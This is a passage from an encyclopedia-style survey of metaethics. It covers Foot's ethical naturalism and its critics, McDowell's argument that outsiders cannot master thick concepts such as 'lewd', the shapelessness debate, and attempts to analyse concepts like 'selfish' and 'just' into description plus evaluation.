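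Survival and breeding explain what owls need, but Foot refuses to explain the human need for justice in the same way. She counts an inability to have children as a defect, but not the choice to have none, because human good differs from the good of plants and animals. Justice may even require someone to die, as the farm boy did. On her view, people need the virtues to live well, which involves more than health and offspring. In the human case we can't replace "needs" with a description of what keeps the creature alive, so the premise about promises seems to be evaluative even if the premise about owls was not.

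### Objections from evolutionary biology

Several critics doubt that Foot's standard fits even animals. William FitzPatrick, in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000), argues that natural selection shapes traits for reproduction, not for the good of the organism that has them. A bull elephant seal, for example, grows enormous and fights his rivals for mates, though this does him great harm. Millum mentions genes that end up in more than their share of an animal's sperm or eggs and may spread even if they make the animal less likely to survive.

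Millum's main objection concerns the word "function". According to Foot, a feature has a function if it has a certain place in the lives of members of the species at a certain time. Millum prefers a definition by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which a trait's function is roughly whatever it did for earlier members of the species that explains why it is still there. Sparrows are mottled brown because predators caught fewer of their brown ancestors, so the colouring's function is camouflage. Biologists can test such claims. Many male crickets give the female a packet of food when they mate, which might nourish the offspring or prolong the mating. Research on the crickets' ancestry and behaviour showed that in most cases it prolongs the mating. Millum complains that Foot and Thompson do not seriously explain how we could find out which natural-historical judgments are true.

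Millum thinks Millikan's definition even allows the kind of reduction that Thompson ruled out. "The S is F" would mean that every S is F in the conditions under which selection favoured F, or in symbols ∀x((Sx ∧ Nx) → Fx), where N stands for those conditions. The history of the species determines the conditions, so biologists would not have to know beforehand what counts as interference. But Foot's ethics would then fail, because evolution is unlikely to have made human beings as virtuous as possible, so a person who functioned well in Millikan's sense might not be a good person. Millum concludes that moral judgments are of a different type from judgments about eyes and roots.

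Foot's defenders answer that she was never talking about adaptations. According to *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot’s Ethical Naturalism*, she and Thompson use the everyday concept of a species, not the specialised one from evolutionary theory. Settegast thinks early critics misread her as trying to reduce ethics to a branch of biology, and so found the biology old-fashioned. John Hacker-Wright and Micah Lott make the stronger claim that biologists also rely on judgments of Thompson's kind, because nobody can recognise living things as such without them. This defence seems right about the word "function", since long before Darwin people knew what eyes and hearts were for without making any claim about natural selection.

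It doesn't tell us how to choose between competing descriptions of a kind. Tim Lewens argued in 2020 that even if we can't help thinking of organisms as instances of life forms, it is unclear what makes one natural-historical judgment true and a rival one false, and the life forms may be something we project onto nature. Foot, for example, calls a free-riding wolf defective because it eats with the pack but doesn't hunt. The philosopher John Hare, R. M. Hare's son, doubts that she is entitled to. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command* reports his argument that whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances, so there is no definite answer to how common it ought to be within a species. "The wolf hunts with the pack" and "some wolves hunt and others live off them" might fit the same wolves equally well. The choice matters more when the competing descriptions are "human beings keep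 promises" and "human beings keep promises when somebody might find out."

Human beings also favour their own group and take revenge, and have done so almost everywhere. Scott Woodcock argues that such facts pose a dilemma for Foot. If typical human behaviour sets the standard, she has to accept morally objectionable results. If it doesn't, her standard does not come from nature. Jordan grants that her standard goes beyond what is empirically typical, but denies that this is a weakness, because she was not trying to justify a particular conception of human goodness. This means Foot does not have to praise revenge, but it also means that we must already know which human traits are good before we can write the natural history from which their goodness was supposed to follow.

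Some philosophers therefore ask whether the view still counts as naturalism. Lott argued in 2020 that it is at least compatible with irreducible normative facts, which naturalists usually reject. Parisa Moosavi replied in 2022 that Foot treats human beings as part of the biological order throughout, and holds that good reasoning tracks what is good for a living thing that can reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, revised in August 2026, describes these debates as ongoing and recommends Jordan's book *The Metaethics of Virtue Ethics* (2026) as an overview.

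### McDowell's rational wolf

John McDowell raised a different objection in "Two Sorts of Naturalism", which appeared in 1995 in the same volume of essays for Foot as Thompson's paper. Wolves need to hunt in packs, and McDowell imagines that one of them acquires reason. This wolf still feels the urge to join the hunt, but he can now step back and ask why he should. It occurs to him that he could idle while the others hunt and still take his share of the meat.

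The fact that wolves need to cooperate is something for a wolf who can reason to consider, but it does not by itself settle what he should do. Natural-historical judgments tolerate exceptions, so the fact that wolves need something does not entail that he needs it. He may do very well as long as the rest of the pack keeps hunting. Even if he did need to cooperate, he could still ask how much weight to give that need. He may agree that idling makes him a defective wolf and not be troubled by it, much as the villain Foot described in 1972 could admit to being a villain.

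Levy (2009) comes to a similar conclusion about people. He allows that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but argues that it cannot serve as a foundation for practical rationality or support a more or less traditional list of virtues. *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, a chapter in a collection on Foot, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the naturalist stresses that her norms are objective norms of the species, she fails to show how they operate in the thinking of someone deciding what to do. If she starts instead from that person's perspective, it becomes hard to see how the species is relevant.

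Thompson responds, in a later appendix to his paper, that McDowell has misunderstood Foot. On Thompson's reading, she does not try to justify justice from outside, by studying human beings as a zoologist studies wolves. He distinguishes three claims in her work. The first is that it is *possible* for a kind of creature to act on reasons other than how to get what it wants. The second is that human beings are in fact such a kind. The third is that the reasons on which human beings act when they reason well include justice, benevolence and prudence. Foot can admit that there might be creatures elsewhere who reason well whenever they satisfy their appetites efficiently, without conceding anything about human beings.

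Thompson says we know from the inside that we are not such creatures ourselves. People generally treat an act's injustice as a reason not to do it. This is part of what makes the human life form the kind it is, and therefore part of what makes it true that injustice is a reason. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) likewise argues against what he calls an exaggerated empiricism about our knowledge of the human life form. He accepts that, at a certain level, our confidence in justice must be groundless, and says that Foot and McDowell agree.

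The reply works as a defence of Foot, but it leaves little of her derivation of evaluations from descriptions of the species. If someone with no sense of justice could not learn from any survey of human life that justice is a reason, then describing the species does not get us to evaluation. Thompson's appeal to what people generally treat as a reason also needs a way to exclude revenge, which people have treated as a reason for just as long. Perhaps they are wrong about revenge, but we would have to argue this using the moral concepts we already have.

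McDowell thinks that we are in this situation anyway. In his version of naturalism, upbringing gives people a *second nature*, a set of habits of thought and feeling through which they recognise reasons. Someone with a good upbringing notices that a remark would be cruel, and in noticing this sees a reason to keep quiet, without working it out from what her species needs.

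## McDowell's argument that outsiders cannot predict how a thick concept applies

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell argued that we cannot always separate recognising cruel remarks from disliking them. A non-cognitivist could agree with him that a good upbringing helps people notice cruelty, and add that it separately teaches them to recognise remarks of a certain kind and to dislike such remarks. McDowell thought that if the two were always separable, a person with no idea why anyone minds cruelty should still be able to learn which remarks people would call cruel.

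### A feature plus an attitude

On the view McDowell attacks, competence with a value concept consists of sensitivity to some feature of the world and a tendency to take a certain attitude to whatever has that feature. The feature must be "there anyway", in McDowell's phrase (quoted in Blomberg 2007, *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*), meaning that it would exist whatever anyone valued.

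The non-cognitivist Allan Gibbard imagines a tribe, the Kumi, who use the word "gopa". As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, when the Kumi observe that someone has killed a member of another group in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is gopa and then glory in it. A visitor who couldn't imagine glorying in such a killing could still learn to identify which killings are gopa.

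Hare had reason to want a feature of this sort behind every thick concept, because he thought moral discussion could be rational only if people used their words consistently. On his account, the descriptive meaning of "courageous" is a rule for applying the word, as the meaning of "red" is, and people who want to make sense to one another have to follow it. McDowell thought that a non-cognitivist who gave up the feature would struggle to explain why calling someone courageous is a judgment and not just "a kind of sounding off". This would not have worried Ayer, who called moral concepts pseudo-concepts, but it matters to anyone who thinks, like Hare, that moral judgments can be right or wrong.

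### The outsider and the word "lewd"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out McDowell's argument roughly as follows:

1. If we can split a thick concept into a descriptive concept with the same extension and an evaluation, then an outsider could master its extension without understanding the evaluation.
2. No outsider could do this.
3. So we cannot split the concept in this way.

To master the extension of a thick term, an outsider has to apply it correctly in new cases, not just memorised ones, and recognise his own errors. McDowell accepts that someone can predict how a community will use a word without sharing its admiration or disgust. His argument concerns an outsider who doesn't even try to make sense of these reactions.

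Suppose such an outsider lives among people who use the word "lewd" and records how they use it. They call a certain dance lewd, and also a wedding toast and one guest's way of eating a peach. They don't call a nude statue or a midwife's examination lewd. The outsider's first guess, "overt sexual display", fails because it excludes the guest eating the peach and includes the statue. He can add a clause for each exception, but he still can't predict whether the insiders will call a new case lewd, such as a life-drawing class in a bar. They will ask whether people come to draw or to leer, and whether the model is being treated with respect, but he doesn't know why these questions matter. He also can't tell when he has made a mistake. If the insiders call a woman lewd for breastfeeding in public and later take it back, he can't tell whether they have corrected an error or started using the word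 differently.

By contrast, someone who has no idea why carpenters want square corners can easily learn which corners are square.

Croom supports the argument with the word "courageous". If we describe courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict, the description fits a man in a hospital who wants to read in peace and resolutely slaps every crying baby in the room, but nobody would call him courageous. Croom adds that we can't repair the description by requiring appropriate determination, since "appropriate" is evaluative. This shows that one short description fails. A longer one might succeed without evaluative words, so the example makes McDowell's claim about outsiders plausible without proving it.

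McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives a more general reason to expect such descriptions to fail. He argues that kindness takes more than attention to other people's feelings, because sparing one person's feelings would sometimes violate another person's rights, and a kind person has to see that the rights then matter more. So we can't separate the sensitivity involved in kindness from that involved in fairness or any other virtue. If he is right, an outsider would have to understand a whole moral outlook to predict the use of a single word. However, McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue never leads anyone to act wrongly. Many people would say that a teacher who raises a struggling pupil's mark is being kind but unfair, and an outsider may find their use of "kind" easier to learn.

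Hare thought it false that outsiders would fail. In a late reply, which Blomberg quotes, he imagines being a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but doesn't esteem them. When he meets someone whose qualities are slightly different, he predicts that people who esteem the familiar qualities will probably esteem these too, and will call this person kind. He says he can make this prediction without esteeming anything himself.

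McDowell never claimed that someone must esteem kindness himself to predict what others will call kind. Hare's hard-bitten man makes this prediction by working out what other people will esteem. If he does this by understanding what they see in kindness, he is not the outsider McDowell had in mind. If he relies only on how closely new qualities resemble old ones, he needs to know which resemblances count. For example, a nurse who tells a frightened patient a comforting lie resembles both people we call kind and people we call condescending.

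Blomberg sees a stand-off between intuitions here, but puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare needs every thick concept to have a descriptive meaning, while McDowell needs only one exception. That seems fair, and it means that McDowell could win the argument with "lewd" alone and leave open whether an outsider could learn "cruel".

### Continuing a number series

People who side with Hare may feel that there must be a common feature. They may ask what else could make it true that we use "lewd" in the same way from one case to the next. McDowell answers with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

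McDowell (1984) says in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* that we naturally think of meaning in contractual terms, as if learning a word obliged us to judge and speak in certain ways from then on. In "Virtue and Reason" he describes a picture that often goes with this thought, in which understanding a rule is like having a mechanism in the mind that runs along rails already laid out.

In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil who has learnt to continue a series by adding 2 reaches 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, and so on. He insists that he is going on as before, and nobody can get him to admit a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was correct, and if asked, he would have said that he was adding 2 each time. So neither his answers nor his explanation showed that he had a mechanism in his mind that would produce 1002. The same is true of everyone else, since each of us has only written finitely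 many numbers.

McDowell thinks we are entitled to be confident that people told to keep adding 2 will write 1002 after 1000. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he says this confidence rests on people's shared interests, feelings and sense of what is similar to what, rather than on a hidden mechanism. It can be frightening to think that nothing more than this makes us agree, and he regards the idea that rules guide us like rails as a consoling myth.

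The use of "lewd" depends on a shared sense of similarity, but that is no objection to the concept if arithmetic depends on one too. McDowell applies this to hard cases, in which one person runs out of arguments and can only say, "But don't you see?" Someone who pictures rules as rails will think that either the speaker knows a formula he hasn't managed to state, or there is no right answer and he is merely deciding what to say. McDowell rejects this choice, because even a proof convinces only people who share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

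McDowell makes a similar point about teaching. A child hears a few examples of what is kind, with some talk about why, and then goes on to new cases by herself. This is remarkable, and it would be just as remarkable if she had worked out an exact formula that her teachers never stated, because she would have had to guess it. McDowell finds it easier to believe that, given a shared human nature and way of life, such teaching changes which similarities she notices.

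Wittgenstein's remarks remove one reason for thinking that there must be a descriptive feature for an outsider to find in the case of "lewd". But they do not show that the outsider would fail to predict how the word applies, because they hold for all words, including "square", which the outsider learns without trouble.

Gerald Lang argues that they even undermine McDowell's argument. If past uses of a word never fix its future use, then an outsider who had found the right descriptive feature might still go wrong in the next case, and his failure would not show that the feature was missing. Croom replies that McDowell needs only the claim that, if the split is possible, the outsider could in principle master the word. We can add that the outsider is human and shares our sense of what is similar in shape, size or number. If "lewd" had a descriptive equivalent, he could follow it as well as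 anyone follows "square".

### What the argument refutes

If McDowell is right about outsiders, his argument refutes descriptive equivalence, the claim that for every thick concept there is an independently intelligible, purely descriptive concept with the same extension. Foot's inference about rudeness could still hold, because behaviour that causes offence by indicating lack of respect might always be rude, even if people are also rude in other ways. An outsider who knew Foot's description could then identify some rude acts but not all.

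Many philosophers have taken the argument to refute separability as well, the view that a thick concept's evaluation and description are distinct components. The argument refutes separability only if separability requires descriptive equivalence, which it may not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "chaste". Suppose the concept consists of a description and the evaluation *morally good*, and that being morally good is a real property of some people and acts. The evaluation could then help to determine what counts as chaste. An outsider with no grasp of moral goodness would misapply the concept, even though its two components are distinct. Section 6 discusses analyses that escape the argument in this way.

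Even if thick concepts have no parts, an outsider might still be able to predict how they apply. "Chaste" could be a single evaluative whole and still apply to exactly the same things as some descriptive concept, as "water" and "H2O" do. An outsider who discovered that descriptive concept could then use it to sort the cases. To rule this out, McDowell's argument needs the stronger claim that there is no such descriptive pattern to discover, which philosophers call shapelessness (see section 5).

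### Blackburn's comparison with the comic

Blackburn replied to McDowell's 1981 paper in the same volume. He accepts that an outsider might be unable to predict how some evaluative words apply, but denies that this is a problem for non-cognitivists. People laugh at puns, pompous officials and dogs on skateboards. Blackburn sees no reason to expect these things to have a descriptive feature in common, and in *Ruling Passions* (1998) he gives "funny" as an example of a word that applies to things with no such shared feature. A person with no sense of humour would be bad at predicting what others will find funny, but we can explain this by his lack of the reaction that guides them. We don't have to suppose that funniness is a further property of the world that he fails to detect.

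Blackburn also answers the charge of sounding off. He says consistency requires only that we worry when we react differently to two cases and can find no difference between them. The things we react to in the same way need not all be of one kind. If we condemn one man for telling a joke and laugh when his friend tells it, we should be able to say what made the difference.

Gibbard takes a similar view of "lewd", which he does not think works like "gopa". In his account, people apply the word based partly on what an act is like and partly on their feelings about what such acts warrant. Non-cognitivists like Gibbard and Blackburn can therefore accept everything McDowell says about the outsider. If a shared reaction guides the insiders, we would expect the outsider to fail to predict how they use the word, so the argument is a problem for Hare's version of non-cognitivism but not for Gibbard's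 or Blackburn's.

McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, asks what the shared reaction to comic things is supposed to be. It has to be amusement and not just an inclination to laugh, because people also laugh when they are embarrassed. But perhaps we can only explain amusement as finding something funny, in which case we can't use amusement to explain the idea of the funny. Nausea is different, since we can understand feeling sick without having the idea that some things are nauseating. Blackburn had written that realists take moral features to be the parents of our sentiments, while followers of Hume take them to be the children. McDowell suggests that the features and sentiments might be siblings, with neither coming first, though he does not commit himself to this about the comic.

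This seriously challenges the idea that we project our reactions onto a world without values, but it is separate from the argument about outsiders. Even if amusement and the funny are siblings, with neither prior to the other, an outsider's inability to predict what we find funny doesn't show it.

Blackburn says that "cruel" and "courageous", unlike "funny", have a recognisable descriptive range. We know, for example, that people usually admire the courageous for overcoming dangers that would daunt others. But this range does not determine exactly which acts the word applies to. A man who drives through a village at top speed to win a bet also overcomes a danger that would daunt others, and most of us would call him reckless. An outsider who knew only what Blackburn tells us would therefore sometimes misapply "courageous".

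### Entering an outlook in imagination

Williams accepted McDowell's argument but held that an observer only has to imagine sharing the outlook. An anthropologist who sees nothing wrong with sexual display may learn to use "lewd" as the locals do by imagining what it would be like to mind it, and this is consistent with McDowell's argument.

J. E. J. Altham thought that this concedes too much. He argued that once the anthropologist has grasped the word through imagination, she can introduce a neutral equivalent, say "lewd*", for the things that the locals call lewd. Croom answers that she will still have to rely on the locals' outlook whenever she applies it to a new case. If so, "lewd*" is not a descriptive equivalent in the sense that McDowell rejects, because nobody could understand it independently of that outlook. But Hare gets part of what he wanted, because the anthropologist can truly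 say that the dance was lewd* without condemning it. The ability to recognise what people condemn is therefore separable from the condemnation.

Blomberg complains that nobody has explained the difference between accepting an evaluation and merely grasping its point. Croom suggests that to grasp the point is to see that an act calls for some evaluation, whether favourable or unfavourable. This seems insufficient for predicting how a concept applies. An anthropologist who knew only that the locals had *some* strong view about sexual display could not tell how they would judge the drawing class in the bar. She has to know what they object to and why. People who have left a strict religious community often know this, and can tell at once what its members would find lewd, though they no longer see anything wrong with it.

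## Whether a descriptive pattern can be learned from examples

An outsider who cannot imagine minding lewdness could still learn to recognise it if all lewd things shared some descriptive feature. Shapelessness is the claim that the things that fall under an evaluative concept share no unifying, purely descriptive similarity, so the outsider would find no such feature.

Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that the "shape" of a concept is whatever real resemblance unites the things it applies to. The claim that evaluative concepts lack a descriptive shape is stronger than the claim that our definitions of evaluative words leave it out. Suppose that all good things, and nothing else, increased happiness. Goodness would then have a descriptive shape, even if "good" did not mean "increases happiness" and people needed centuries of moral argument to discover the connection.

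### Cruel acts and a painful procedure

The usual examples come from the philosopher Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel. A doctor who pushes a needle into a patient's lower back to draw off fluid (a spinal tap) causes pain without being cruel. Little thinks we can't say what the first three acts have in common, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

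We can see why if we try to state the pattern. "Causes pain" includes the spinal tap. "Causes unwanted pain that does the victim no good" excludes it, but includes many engagements broken off as gently as possible. If we add that the agent must want the other person to suffer, we exclude the forgotten invitation.

*Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen 2014) quotes a similar series of examples about kindness from Kirchin. Refusing to share chocolate with a small child may be cruel, but it can be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share the chocolate after all. Kirchin suggests that the variations could continue indefinitely.

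These examples show that some short rules fail. They are weaker evidence that every rule would fail, since there could be a pattern too complicated for anyone to put into words. Väyrynen reports that the strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, evaluative concepts are shapeless. He adds that, for all he knows, they are not.

### What supervenience guarantees

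Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that the evaluative supervenes on the descriptive, meaning that two things can't differ evaluatively unless they also differ descriptively. If two spinal taps are exactly alike in the pain they cause, the doctor's motives, the patient's consent and every other descriptive respect, either both are cruel or neither is.

Supervenience may seem to guarantee a descriptive pattern. If we wrote a complete description of every possible cruel act and joined the descriptions with "or", every cruel act would fit at least one of them, and by supervenience anything that fitted one would be cruel. The combined description would therefore have the same extension as "cruel".

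But the list of cruel acts might never end, and nobody could compile it without already knowing which acts are cruel. Reading the first million entries wouldn't help anyone guess the next one unless the entries had something in common. McDowell made this point in his 1981 paper. Supervenience requires us to find a descriptive difference whenever we judge two cases differently, but it doesn't require the cases we judge alike to form a group that anyone could recognise from their descriptions. McDowell concluded only that supervenience allows shapelessness, and Roberts says that neither side has a conclusive argument.

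### The argument from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that there must be a descriptive pattern. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they argue against moral particularism, which they take to hold that no set of principles connects descriptive facts with moral verdicts. They begin with the way descriptive information changes our minds. We learn that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly, change our verdict when we hear that she did it to save a life, and change it back when we find out that many more people died as a result.

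Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their main argument roughly as follows:

1. People learn a moral word from finitely many examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which the learners have latched on to.
4. So there is a pattern, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can state it.

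They apply this argument to every word, including "game", which Wittgenstein thought applied to things united only by overlapping resemblances. They reply that if some games have feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, then all games share the feature of having F1 or F2 or F3. Someone who knew these three features could recognise a game she had never seen before, which a list of existing games wouldn't help her do.

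Without a pattern, they argue, the acts we call right would be "a mess" descriptively, and it would be incredible that we apply one word to them so consistently. They also note that we expect people to justify their verdicts by descriptive similarities and differences. We ask those who defend abortion why they oppose infanticide, and those who oppose contraception as unnatural why they don't object to spectacles. However, supervenience already explains this expectation, since these people give different verdicts on cases that look alike. It doesn't follow that we must have found the same descriptive feature whenever we give the same verdict.

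Tsu collects several objections to the third step. Jay Garfield argues that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that someone should have stated such a pattern by now. This doesn't seem to follow, because most of us recognise our friends' faces without being able to say how. Dancy, the best-known particularist, appeals instead to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature common to all birds. But being close enough to a typical bird is also a pattern, if we can say in descriptive terms what counts as close. So we need to know how learners judge which cases are close to one another.

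### How much the examples leave open

Suppose acts differ in only five yes-or-no respects: whether someone suffers, whether the agent intends it, whether the victim agreed, whether she benefits, and whether she could have fought back. There are then 2^5, or 32, kinds of act. A concept can apply or fail to apply to each kind, so there are 2^32 possible concepts, about 4.3 billion. All of them respect supervenience, because each gives the same verdict on all acts of the same kind.

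Suppose a teacher correctly tells a child which of 20 kinds are cruel. Twelve kinds remain, so 2^12, or 4,096, concepts fit everything the teacher said. Any given untaught kind is cruel under exactly half of these concepts. The examples alone therefore give the child no reason to classify it either way, even though she has seen well over half of all the kinds.

She needs to favor some concepts over others. For example, if she considers only concepts that depend on at most two of the five features, she has just 112 candidates. If the right one is among them, 20 kinds chosen at random will almost always be enough to identify it.

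She also has to pay attention to these five features and not to others. Guarini (2010) observes in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* that any two people are alike in infinitely many ways, because neither is one fish, neither is two fish, and so on.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore seem right that nobody could learn "cruel" from a few examples if it applied to acts at random. But the calculation doesn't show how children judge which acts are similar. They might prefer simple descriptive rules, or they might group acts partly by what they mind about those acts. In the second case, children who mind the same things as their teachers could learn the word even if cruel acts had no descriptive feature in common.

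### A resemblance that depends on people's concerns

Roberts and Dancy take this second view. According to Roberts, if a thick concept is an evaluative whole with no separate parts, then the feature that unites its instances is evaluative, and someone without the concept cannot pick out that feature. Dancy counts evaluative concepts among those whose point comes from a human interest or concern, and thinks nobody can grasp what they apply to without engaging with that concern.

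Tsu illustrates the idea with the Chinese concept of filial piety. An elderly man dances in colourful costumes in front of his aged parents, and a Chinese observer sees this as an act of piety. A stranger might watch several performances and notice what they have in common, with no idea why they are pious. The stranger would then be unlikely to guess that hiding bad news from one's parents could also be pious.

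Tsu also finds it credible that people could apply one word consistently to very different things. We call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although they differ in structure and chemical composition. This is a poor comparison for "cruel", because a chemist with no interest in ornaments could identify jade perfectly by memorising two minerals. The comparison would be closer if an unlimited number of minerals counted as jade.

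A more serious difficulty is that people's concerns are also facts about the world. A psychologist might describe, in neutral terms, which acts upset people who care about others. If cruel acts were exactly those that would upset such people in certain circumstances, they would share a descriptive feature, though one that involves our reactions. Väyrynen notes that tying evaluative concepts to people's responses leads to shapelessness only if we can't specify those responses, and the conditions under which they count, in purely descriptive terms.

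Perhaps the psychologist can't choose whose reactions to use as her standard without making a value judgment. Many Romans enjoyed watching men kill each other in the arena, so she must not take her standard from them. If she excludes them because they didn't care about others as they should have, she is no longer giving a pure description. If she excludes them by a neutral test, such as how much they knew about the victims' lives, it is an open question whether everyone who passes the test will be upset by the right things. Roberts's argument requires that every neutral test fail in some cases, and nobody has shown this.

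### The comparison with pain

Väyrynen argues that even if Little is right about "cruel", the point isn't specific to evaluative words. It is hard to say what burns, migraines, broken toes and all other painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" doesn't seem to be an evaluative word. Philosophers have also failed to define "horse" and "red" in other terms. In biology, knocking out a gene sometimes makes no difference to how an animal develops, while removing a few cells disrupts it badly, so biologists may be unable to replace their classifications of animal parts with descriptions of genes and cells.

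If "cruel" is like "painful", nobody can learn which acts are cruel from other descriptions alone. But the outsider may lack only the concept of cruelty, which might itself be descriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* adds that how painful something is depends on both the pain's intensity and its duration, which people weigh differently in different contexts. "Courageous" may similarly combine the size of a risk with the value of what someone hopes to gain by taking it. An outsider who didn't know how people weighed these factors would misapply the word, whether or not it was evaluative.

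Roberts's answer to this kind of comparison is that animals may have nothing in common at the level of the more basic features that make them animals, but they share the property of being an animal, which is not evaluative. She could say that pains likewise share a non-evaluative property, whereas cruel acts share an evaluative one. This answer depends on cruelty being an evaluative property, which Väyrynen thinks shapelessness can't establish. He seems right. We would need some other reason to think that "cruel" is evaluative before we could learn anything about values from its resistance to definition.

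McDowell might not be troubled, since he thinks that even in arithmetic people rely on a shared sense of how to apply a rule. But if he is right, the difficulty of defining "cruel" doesn't set ethics apart from arithmetic, and by itself it is no more of a problem for non-cognitivists than for anyone else.

### Guarini's neural network

In reply to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. A neural network is a program that can learn to sort cases without being given a rule for doing so. Training adjusts the numerical strengths of its connections until its outputs match the answers supplied with the examples.

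Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that in 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on 22 short cases, each labelled permissible or not. For instance, Jack killing Jill was permissible if it saved innocent lives, but not if it made Jack a lot of money. Guarini then gave the network 38 further cases, and it classified them relatively well. However, its verdicts depended on the choice of training cases, and it could end up classifying men's and women's actions differently unless those cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. It also could not state a principle or give a reason for any of its verdicts.

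Guarini later trained a larger network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The cases combined two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. He found that the network's internal representations clearly separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. They also reflected other similarities between cases, though the training had not specified which cases were similar. Guarini doubts that this supports Dancy, because he thinks modest principles best describe what the network does. On such a principle, killing always counts against an act, but something else, such as self-defence, may outweigh it.

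The network has no concern for Jack or Jill, but its success is only limited evidence that a learner can pick up moral distinctions from descriptions alone. Guarini had already chosen a few phrases that matter morally, and so had picked out much of what a child must notice through its own sense of similarity. One of these phrases mentions "innocent" lives, and "innocent" may not be purely descriptive. He also tested the thin concept of permissibility, not a thick one such as cruelty. Language models are a better test because they learn "cruel" from ordinary text, not from a short list of prepared phrases (see section 13).

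## Analyses into description plus evaluation, and their critics

Even if cruel acts share no descriptive feature, the concept of cruelty might still have a descriptive part and an evaluative part, which together pick out the right acts. Defenders of separability have tried to show how such parts could fit together by analysing particular concepts. Defenders of inseparability, who think a thick concept is a single whole without such parts, have to explain how it can still both describe and evaluate.

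### Why "bad, and puts oneself first" fails

The simplest analysis joins the description and the evaluation with "and", so that an act is selfish if the agent puts herself first and the act is bad. Suppose a woman has looked after her brother's children on four evenings this week. When he asks for a fifth, she keeps it for herself and turns him down with a nasty remark about his weight. She puts herself first, and her refusal is bad because of the remark, but it isn't selfish. An act is selfish only if its badness has something to do with putting oneself first.

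On another analysis, a selfish act puts the agent first and is *therefore* bad. But if putting oneself first were enough to make an act bad, then spending a free evening on oneself would always be selfish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on this analysis, the description applies to exactly the same acts as "selfish". An outsider could then identify selfish acts without evaluating them, which McDowell thought impossible.

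Blackburn's early examples were close to the simple analysis. He imagined slim teenagers who use the word "fat" to describe people and a sneering tone to condemn them. Even here, the teenagers' attitude affects whom they call fat in that tone. Blackburn remarked that the tenor Pavarotti was unquestionably fat, but many people who sneer at fatness would hesitate to sneer at him.

By 2013, Blackburn thought that nobody still believed a description alone fixes what counts as cruel or courageous (quoted in Kirchin). His example is "pig-headed", which means *unduly* firm and hard to persuade. Two people may agree that a juror held out against the other eleven for six days but disagree about whether she was pig-headed, because one of them thinks she was right to hold out. Blackburn still finds a descriptive and an evaluative element in the concept, but we need both to tell who is pig-headed. The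 more developed analyses use the same idea.

### Burton on particular instances

In 1992 Stephan Burton proposed that a thick concept evaluates something in virtue of a *particular instance* of a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to "selfish". An act is selfish if it is bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself first. The woman who kept her fifth evening put herself first, but doing so wasn't bad on that occasion. It would have been bad if her brother had been in hospital and the children had had nobody else. The meaning of "selfish" doesn't list the circumstances that make putting oneself first bad. They might include how many other people lose out, and whether the agent is keeping back money or emotional support.

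An outsider who can recognise every case of putting oneself first will therefore count too many acts as selfish. To leave out the innocent ones, he has to know which acts are bad. McDowell's argument does not refute Burton's analysis, because the analysis also implies that the outsider will fail.

The words "in a certain way" cause the difficulty. Suppose a doctor takes the first dose of a scarce vaccine during an epidemic because she will be treating the sick. A rumour spreads that doctors are hoarding the vaccine, and several people get hurt in a riot. It was bad that she put herself first on this occasion, but she was not selfish. Burton has to exclude this sort of badness, but if he does so by requiring the act to be bad in the way that selfish acts are bad, his analysis is circular.

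### Elstein and Hurka on justice and courage

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offered two patterns of analysis in 2009. The first is for concepts that only partly specify which features a thing must have. In their view, many thick concepts lie between "good", which leaves entirely open which features make a thing good, and a slur such as "kraut", which completely specifies whom it applies to. For example, a distribution is just if it is good and has certain features, belonging to it *as a distribution*, that would make any distribution with them good. The meaning of "just" doesn't specify these features.

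Suppose two carpenters are to share £900, and one has made 20 chairs and the other 10. An egalitarian thinks £450 each would be just. Someone who believes in reward according to merit thinks it would be just to give £600 to the one who made 20 chairs and £300 to the other. If the egalitarian meant "equal" by "just" and the believer in merit meant "in proportion to work", they would not be disagreeing. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, they mean the same thing and disagree about which features make a distribution good. An outsider who knew only that "just" applies to distributions could not predict which division either would choose.

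But a distribution may be good as a distribution without being just. Someone might think it is always good for a society's wealth to be concentrated in a few hands, because great fortunes pay for cathedrals and orchestras, and still think such a distribution unjust. Elstein and Hurka's analysis implies that she contradicts herself, though she does not seem to. They could reply that the distribution must be good with respect to what people are owed. But what people are owed is hard to explain without relying on the concept of justice.

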